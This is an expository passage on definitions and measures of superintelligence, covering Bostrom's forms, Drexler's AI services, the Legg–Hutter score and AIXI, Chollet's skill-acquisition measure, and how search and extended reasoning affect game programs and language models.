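Bostrom's second form, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

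Bostrom compared collective superintelligence with today's companies, academic fields and humanity as a whole, rather than with one human mind. A large company can already do many things that no individual can, so by the standard of one mind, collective superintelligence might have existed for centuries. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 definition of ASI also uses groups of experts as its standard.

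A collective does best on problems that people can divide into parts, work on separately and check part by part, and does badly when the parts depend heavily on one another. Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equivalent of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

MegaEarth also assumes that more geniuses would mean proportionately more discoveries. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, the commenter Phil Goetz objected that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. He added that there are far more trained composers now than in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. Goetz said he had counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed organisation, because researchers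 in a field can follow only so many results.

Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had taken the easiest discoveries. One commenter who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first Nobel-winning experiments had been fairly simple, but that a few years later a publishable result required a stack of several flawless layers with wires in exact positions. Neither explanation is settled, and Goetz did not present his data in the discussion. But if either is right, a million times as many people would produce much less than a million times as much science.

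A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in Bostrom's words, "vastly qualitatively smarter". He illustrates this first by comparing people with other animals. Elephants have larger brains than ours, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, but none of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans as people do. His other example is congenital amusia, a condition in which people cannot recognise or hum simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. If some people lack a specialised ability that others have, there may be useful abilities that all humans lack.

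This form is the hardest to test for because we have never met a mind of higher quality than the best human minds, and it is not clear what it would mean for one to be ten times better. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, and ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one, but there is no obvious way to do the same calculation for quality.

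### How far one form can replace another

Bostrom answered this question by separating a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building something else. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. If humans can build a superintelligence, they have that indirect reach too, which is why Genewein and colleagues limited their experts to 2010 technology.

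Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, while a collective is most useful for work that people can divide among themselves. *Superintelligence 5* argues that one fast worker can usually replace many slower ones, because it can do the parts of a shared task one after another without having to communicate. A group has the advantage of varied knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try different approaches in turn. Adding workers cannot make up for a lack of speed in the same way, since nine more people do not help with a step that has to wait for the previous one.

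Bostrom thought that quality superintelligence was, in a vague sense, the most capable form. He speculated that some problems might have no steps that anyone could check separately and might require ideas too complicated for human minds. These might include certain scientific breakthroughs and some of philosophy's oldest questions. His speculation seems hard to confirm in advance, since a problem that nobody has solved may only need more time.

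### Better equipment or a new kind of thinking

The physicist David Deutsch rejected the idea of a superhuman mind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a machine might think faster and hold more in memory, but it would be doing the same kind of thinking with better equipment, which people could also use. Vinge's comparison with dogs would therefore fail, because dogs are not universal explainers, whereas humans are, and no mind could understand things that are in principle beyond a universal explainer.

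A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any procedure that a computer can, one step at a time, so in principle no computable problem is out of human reach.

The reply is that a claim about what is possible "in principle" leaves out how long it would take. A processor that performs two billion operations a second does in one second what would take a person, at one operation a second, about 63 years without sleep. A person could also carry out every step of a program without understanding it any better. Bostrom claimed only that some problems are beyond other forms of intelligence "for all practical purposes". His definitions compare performance, so a system that greatly outperformed the best people would meet them whether the cause was better equipment or a new kind of thinking.

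Better equipment might also change how a mind thinks. People can hold about four or five chunks in working memory. Bostrom suggested that a mind with room for many more could grasp some relationships at a glance, as a chess master grasps a position, while we have to work them out laboriously. Notes extend human memory, but they do not let us consider everything in them at once. Deutsch may still be right that we could eventually understand anything such a mind could, but his argument gives no reason to think we would do so in a useful amount of time.

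### A collection of specialist services

Most of these definitions suggest a single machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead proposed many separate systems that each perform a limited task and together cover every task people want done. He called this comprehensive AI services. A city planning a bridge might use one service to forecast traffic, another to design the structure and another to check the design, while its officials chose between the options.

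One of the services develops new services, so the collection can extend itself to new tasks and speed up AI research without any single machine rewriting itself. In Drexler's view, agents would be one product among many, and general intelligence does not have to take the form of one agent with its own goals.

Under Bostrom's 2014 account, such a collection would probably count as a collective superintelligence if it vastly outperformed existing organisations across many very general domains. Loose organisation would not disqualify it, since MegaEarth is just a population with ordinary telephones and computers. It is doubtful, though, whether a program that only forecasts traffic is an "intellect" at all. His 1997 definition is stricter, because it excluded the scientific community for being too loosely organised. Good remarked in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would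 be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

The collection would also have to handle problems that fall between its specialities, where Lenat and Feigenbaum expected collections of expert programs to fail. Drexler proposes developing a new service to fill the gap. If that takes an hour, the collection is hardly worse off than a single general system that must learn the task, but if it takes a year, the collection may be unable to help with an unfamiliar emergency, even if it can eventually cover every task.

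## Mathematical definitions of intelligence, 2007 to 2019

The definitions by Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Chalmers use words such as "far" and "practically every", which do not specify the margin over humans or the range of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to replace such words with a number. They summarised dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that summary into a formula. The formula gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, a score between 0 and 1.

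### The Legg–Hutter score

For an agent π, the score is

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each μ in the sum is an environment, meaning anything the agent can deal with in turns, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, and replies with an action. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.

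V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads. If a perfect run is worth 1, an agent can expect 0.5 by always guessing one head and 0.25 by always guessing two. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from the rewards.

An agent's total reward also depends on how many turns are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to set one deadline for every environment. Each environment's rewards can total at most 1, so each has its own balance between early and late rewards.

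K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because they contain no pattern that a shorter program could use. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, which graders would mark wrong.

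For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in the simplest (weight 1/2) | Reward in the middle one (1/4) | Reward in the most complex (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in the most complex | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| Specialist in the simplest | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5375 |

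The last score, for example, is 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.1. Without the weights, the rewards would total 1.5 for the generalist, 1.4 for the specialist in the most complex environment, and 1.2 for the specialist in the simplest. The weights move the specialist in the simplest environment from last place to first. They determine how much breadth counts relative to depth, and which specialty counts most.

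In the full formula, mastering one complicated task has almost no effect on an agent's score. If it took 1,000 bits to describe chess, a perfect record at chess would add at most 2^(−1000), which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The program would score a little in almost every environment, while Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess. Complex environments are so numerous that together they can still affect the score, but only for an agent that does well in a great many of them.

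A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly there. Their score therefore does not directly measure ability at hard problems, which is what people usually mean by expertise.

Nobody knows how well a person would score. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in very simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so people might not be far ahead of some learning algorithms. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argued that a single agent combining the programs of 2020 for translation, games, art and so on would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. He did not calculate this, and most of his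 examples are complicated human tasks, each of which would have a tiny weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. Still, his conclusion illustrates how much an average over all possible problems can differ from what people ordinarily mean by "smarter".

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg devised the score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the weight 2^(−K). As it gains experience, it lowers the weight of environments that predicted badly and drops those that have been ruled out. Before each action, it calculates the expected reward of every course of action across all possible futures and takes the first step of the best one.

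For example, suppose only two descriptions still fit, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as four times as likely as the second. If going left gives a reward of 1 under the first description and 0 under the second, and going right gives the reverse, AIXI expects 0.8 from going left and 0.2 from going right, so it goes left.

No computer can run AIXI. No general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result, because some candidate programs run forever and no method can always identify them. Even with the values of K, working through every possible future would take far too long.

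AIXI is still useful as an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place it at the far end of a scale from AGI through ASI, and suggest that increasingly powerful ASIs could approach it but never reach it. They warn against comparing it directly with a finished language model. Because AIXI is a way of learning, a fair comparison would match it against the model's design and training method, or match the finished model against AIXI after it had received the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to do better only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

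### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. The choice of machine makes a limited difference when researchers only want to measure complexity, because any general-purpose machine can run a translator for another machine's programs. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator. If the shortest program is a billion bits long, a thousand-bit translator hardly matters.

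In the Legg–Hutter score, however, K is an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Suppose a different machine has a short program for the third environment in the table and a longer one for the first, so that the weights become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The ranking then reverses, although the agents are unchanged. The specialist in the third environment rises from 0.275 to 0.575, the generalist stays at 0.4375, and the specialist in the first falls from 0.5375 to 0.2.

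Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI gets the top score only if it is scored with the same machine it uses. With a different machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof about AIXI uses an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and gives the full reward if it is any other. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

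A bad choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI takes its starting beliefs from the same weights. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior" that gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows a fixed routine, but never gives any reward again after AIXI deviates. AIXI then follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience cannot correct this belief, because AIXI would have to deviate to test it. If the routine predicts only every third binary digit correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another set of starting beliefs that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on its time and program length, from acting at all.

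Adding deliberate exploration would help, but in some environments a single experiment can be fatal. Leike and Hutter note that one agent that explores deliberately has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Legg and Hutter recognised the dependence on the reference machine in 2007. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. This is a reasonable reply to the rigged examples, and Leike and Hutter agree that those machines are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that his method gave no stable answer. Requiring short translators to and from some standard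 machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights given to those environments. Legg and Hutter can reply that some unequal weighting is necessary, since the no-free-lunch theorem implies that all methods do equally well on average if every problem counts equally. That is a good argument for unequal weights, but not for basing them on simplicity. Genewein and colleagues use the score only to support their view that intelligence is a continuum, and that view does not depend on exact scores.

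### Thinking time and the anytime test

The score does not account for the agent's computing time. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves after a second's thought. The imaginary System D, which is poor in its first minute but better than any expert after a month, would score no lower for taking the month. Even an impossibly large table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if the answers were good enough.

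Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if limited resources are unavoidable, every real agent already faces them, so the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they thought it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

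The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size. It is less convincing as an argument against accounting for time, because a late answer can be a worse answer, as when a correct diagnosis comes after the patient has died.

Nobody can compute K exactly, either, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype that tested artificial agents in a sample of environments. An earlier test by the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, asked people to complete series of letters such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. He avoided the problem with K by rating the complexity of each series with Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2^10) steps scores 30, while a 10-bit program that runs for about a trillion (2^40)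 steps scores 50, so the shorter program counts as more complex.

The C-Test gave plausible results when people took it, but Legg and Hutter objected that it was passive, since test takers predict letters and never have to act.

In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, a computer scientist in Australia, proposed a timed, interactive test called an anytime intelligence test. As in Legg and Hutter's definition, the agent acts in a series of environments and collects rewards, but a version of Kt replaces K. The test starts with a very simple environment and a very short period, and the periods grow longer as it goes on. The next environment is more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly. The examiner can stop the test at any point and calculate a score, which is more reliable the longer the test has run. Rewards can be negative, and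 random actions earn nothing on average, so an agent gains no advantage just by acting quickly.

Kt accounts only for how long the environment takes to compute. The agent's own thinking time matters because of the clock. The anytime test makes the time limit explicit, but someone still has to choose it, and that choice could decide whether System D beats System C, which answers instantly.

In 2011, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues gave a simplified intelligence test to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. People and Q-learning scored about the same, although Q-learning is clearly not as intelligent as a person. The test probably missed most of what people can do, because its small, abstract environments gave them no chance to use language or their knowledge of the world.

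### Chollet and the price of a skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that AI researchers were paying too much attention to skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same level at a task, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

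We tend to treat skill as evidence of intelligence because in people it usually is. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also be useful for many other things. This reasoning fails for a machine whose developers have, as Chollet puts it, "bought" its skill, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. By this standard, much of the intelligence behind MYCIN belonged to the people who wrote its rules.

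Chollet's example of skill acquired through data is a program that stores situations together with good responses. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With unlimited data, it could play any video game at any level, although it would understand nothing beyond how similar situations are to each other.

OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could beat top human players. But it played only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. Chollet concluded that the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled his lookup program. Large language models have since coped with many requests that their developers did not specifically prepare them for.

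In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

> intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

A task's value is how much we care about it, and the skill is a level that counts as good enough. Chollet measures the remaining three quantities as shares of the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share already present in the system when it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after combining the system's initial knowledge with the simplest solution that works perfectly in training. This difficulty is zero for a task that only repeats the training.

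Suppose two systems learn a new board game well enough to beat a good club player. One practises for a weekend, while the other stores billions of positions and copies the move from the most similar one. We give them the following invented values, and set both the value of the task and the required skill to 1.

| | Weekend learner | Stored positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | 0.10 | 0.10 |
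| Experience | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Result | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |

Both systems pass the test of skill, and with enough extra positions the second might beat the first. Yet the first is more than 28 times as intelligent on Chollet's measure. The difference would become obvious if someone enlarged the board, because most of the second system's stored positions would then be useless.

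Chollet also disagreed with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count. They wanted a measure free of any human point of view. He thought this was a mistake because human intelligence, like human fitness, is general only within limits. A fit person can swim a lake or climb Everest, but cannot survive on Venus. Likewise, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest. Chollet therefore limited his measure to tasks that matter to people.

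Genewein and colleagues accept that someone might want to restrict the Legg–Hutter score in the same way, to tasks of present and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also suggest keeping those tasks but giving them less weight.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts Chollet's view that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". Chollet's formula partly supports this doubt. If a system already contains the solution to a task when measurement starts, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and so is the system's score on that task. A chess master who sees the right move at once would get no credit for it unless measurement began before the master learned chess. Chollet could reply that this is intended, since he regards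 skill as the product of intelligence. He also wrote that he was offering a useful definition, not the one true definition.

Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task is fixed and doing it well is the only goal. A patient who needs an operation, for example, cares how skilled the surgeon is, not how many years the surgeon took to learn. He objects to measuring skill alone in systems that must handle situations their makers did not foresee. A definition of superintelligence therefore has to consider how a machine got its skill if it concerns new problems, but not if it concerns only work people already know how to specify.

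The formula also shares two weaknesses with the Legg–Hutter score. It depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, and it ignores how long the system spends computing. Chollet's practical alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that later AI systems learned to solve. To keep test-takers' prior knowledge roughly equal, the puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small quantities can be counted and compared.

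Chollet saw no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit. A machine could exceed it by learning from less experience or learning a wider range of things. Such a machine might know almost nothing on its first day and fail every professional exam, so it would not yet be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, even if it could pass them all a month later.

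## Fast judgement and long reasoning in experiments, from 1997

Engineers can switch off deliberate reasoning in a game-playing program, whereas psychologists can only interfere with a person's, for example by hurrying them. Most such programs combine an evaluation, which estimates how good a position is, with a search, which works through possible moves and replies. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Turing. The evaluation corresponds to fast judgement and the search to deliberate reasoning, so engineers can measure each by comparing the program with and without its search.

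### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997. It relied mostly on search. In its longer searches, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). In that time it could look about six moves ahead for each player along every line, and further along lines where one side had few sensible replies.

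A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so two players can make their next six moves each in roughly 500 million billion ways. Deep Blue could cover them only because it stopped analysing a move as soon as it found a reply good enough to rule that move out.

Deep Blue's fast judgement was also elaborate. Special chips scored each position on more than 8,000 features, such as king safety. An earlier version with about 6,400 features had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation. They also more than doubled the number of chips and made each one faster, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

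Deep Thought, an ancestor of Deep Blue, examined about 700,000 positions a second but lost a correspondence chess match to Mike Valvo. Its builders concluded that Valvo had looked significantly deeper than the machine, because a strong player follows only the lines that seem to matter.

### The same program with and without search

Go has far more legal moves than chess, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned one by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its search then follows the more promising moves and skips many others.

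In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the network alone, having it play the move it rated most probable. It reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

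Even so, the network alone was a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which was rated 3,144 when using search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds judging each legal move. This gave 15.3 billion judgements, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network to predict the judgements directly from the position. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

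The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training, so it had not simply memorised them.

The table below gives ratings from two separate tournaments. Go and chess ratings use different scales, so only the gains are worth comparing between them, and only roughly.

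| Program | Game | Best result without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Chess | 2,299 | None | None |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Chess | None | 2,711 | None |

Every program tested both with and without search played better with it. The gain was much larger in Go than in chess, but AlphaGo Zero had five seconds per move while the two chess programs followed only 400 lines of play, so the difference may have little to do with the games themselves.

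The network earned its grandmaster rating in blitz games against humans, but against other programs it was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games that programs play out, because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Blitz also gives human players very little time to reason. A grandmaster with two hours to think would be a harder opponent, while the network would play no better.

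The network also had some help from search. It could recognise a won position but fail to carry out the win, because when several moves all looked almost certain to win, it could switch between plans without ever delivering checkmate. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves once all of them had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

Fast judgement sometimes works where search does badly. In a chess "fortress", the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. Search has trouble with fortresses because every line it follows continues with no sign that the attack will fail. In the Leela Chess Zero team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network found the only move that reached such a defence and correctly judged the position a draw.

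### How long searches train quick judgement

A search works out one position at a time, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that it learns nothing that carries over to other positions. A network can generalise, but it needs good moves to learn from. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber combined the two in expert iteration, a method that repeats four steps. They compared it to the way people improve their intuition through repeated study.

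1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. A search, guided by the network, studies each position at length.
3. The researchers train a new network to predict the result of the search from the position alone.
4. The new network guides the next search, which is stronger as a result.

AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way. During training, its search followed 1,600 lines of play before each move. If 1,200 of them began with one move, 300 with a second and 100 with a third, training would push the network towards giving those moves probabilities of about 75%, 19% and 6% without searching. The network also learned to predict the winner.

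Anthony and his colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first teacher was a simple search that played out 10,000 simulated games before each move. After training on about 400,000 positions, a network playing without search won 87 of 162 games against it, so the network played about as well as its teacher in a tiny fraction of the time.

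They then used this network to guide the search. The guided version beat the original search in 97% of games, although consulting the network made it half as fast. In this case, better fast judgement improved play far more than doubling the thinking time, since the original search won only 56% of games when given twice as many simulations.

However, the network matched a fairly weak teacher, since the original search played its simulated games largely at random. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from a much better teacher, Stockfish, but still finished 412 points below it after billions of examples. They could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap or whether a different design was needed.

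### An exchange rate between training and thinking

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on training or on test-time compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and varied how much they searched during play. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well.

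For example, a program that examines 512 positions per move could be replaced by one with ten times the training that examines only 34, or one with a hundred times the training that examines two or three. The trade-off between training and search ends at one position, where there is no search left to remove.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose the original training uses as much compute as the searching in a million games. Ten times the training uses extra compute equal to the searching in nine million games, and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search compute in each game after that. The extra training saves compute overall only after about 9.6 million games, so a program that will play only once should rely on search instead.

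Jones had expected thinking to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that the two were so nearly interchangeable. He suggested that thinking can take little compute because it involves finding a good move in only one position, while training must prepare the network for all positions.

There is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, not universal laws. Hex on a small board is also an unusually easy case, because perfect play is achievable and the rules never change.

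Even within one game, playing strength depends on how thinking time is used as well as how much there is. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish was rated 2,711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and 2,935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on the whole position. The total time was about the same, but in the second case Stockfish could spend more of it on the good moves.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

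A large language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does a fixed amount of calculation for each. If it answers immediately, it must do all the work within that amount. If it writes intermediate steps first, it can use each one to work out the next, as a person might use paper to multiply 17 by 24.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a language model called PaLM some school mathematics problems, along with a few solved examples to follow. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples contained only answers, and 57% when they also showed the steps.

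OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained specifically to reason at length. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce the successful ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI also reported that the score rose steadily with more training and with more time to think.

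OpenAI gave few details of the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025. Its researchers gave a model, R1-Zero, problems whose answers a program could check, had it write several solutions to each, and rewarded those that ended in the correct answer and followed a required layout. They did not show it how to reason. During training, its solutions grew much longer, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

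AlphaGo Zero's training, a form of expert iteration, turned the results of a long search into a quick judgement. DeepSeek's training instead made the model better at reasoning slowly, and the model still had to write out the steps each time.

Many developers now let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, so researchers can test one model at several settings, and they usually find diminishing returns. ARC Prize, which runs tests descended from Chollet's grid puzzles, plots the same model at different reasoning levels on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* and notes that the gains typically flatten as thinking time increases.

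In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC puzzles at a lower computation setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists several models from 2026 that score 98.5% on the same test, so extra computation could raise their scores by at most 1.5 percentage points.

On long tasks, more reasoning effort can have a small effect compared with the difference between models. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, which was 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 11.4 points, so the higher setting added 1.7. These are OpenAI's own figures. Medium effort already includes a good deal of reasoning, so they do not show how the model would do if it had to answer at once.

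How a system uses its earlier reasoning can matter more than how much reasoning it does. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one action to the next and compress it when it grew too long. The score roughly tripled, while the model wrote about one-sixth as much. Without those settings, the model had to rediscover what it had already worked out. This was also the company's own experiment, but the explanation is plausible, because a person who forgot every previous move would need longer to think too.

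### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which people do worse when they explain their thinking. In one, a person sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judges whether new strings follow them too. People often learn to do this without being able to state the rules, and trying to state them makes their judgements less accurate.

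Language models had the same difficulty. On this task o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, but GPT-4o also did worse when the researchers told it to write out its steps. But on three other tasks where explaining makes people perform worse, writing out steps did not harm the models' performance and sometimes improved it, possibly because a model can process far more text at once than a person can hold in working memory.

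In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found other tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one, the researchers told models that you have an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability that the fruits are particular varieties, and asked how many fruits you have. The longer Anthropic's Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the probability and miss the obvious answer, two. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring the irrelevant detail, but were more easily misled when a simple question resembled a famous puzzle.

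These results show that longer reasoning can hurt, but the researchers built the questions to cause mistakes, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to find an error, but also more chances to treat irrelevant details as important.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy versions, models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard versions, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write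 less, although they were well below their output limit.

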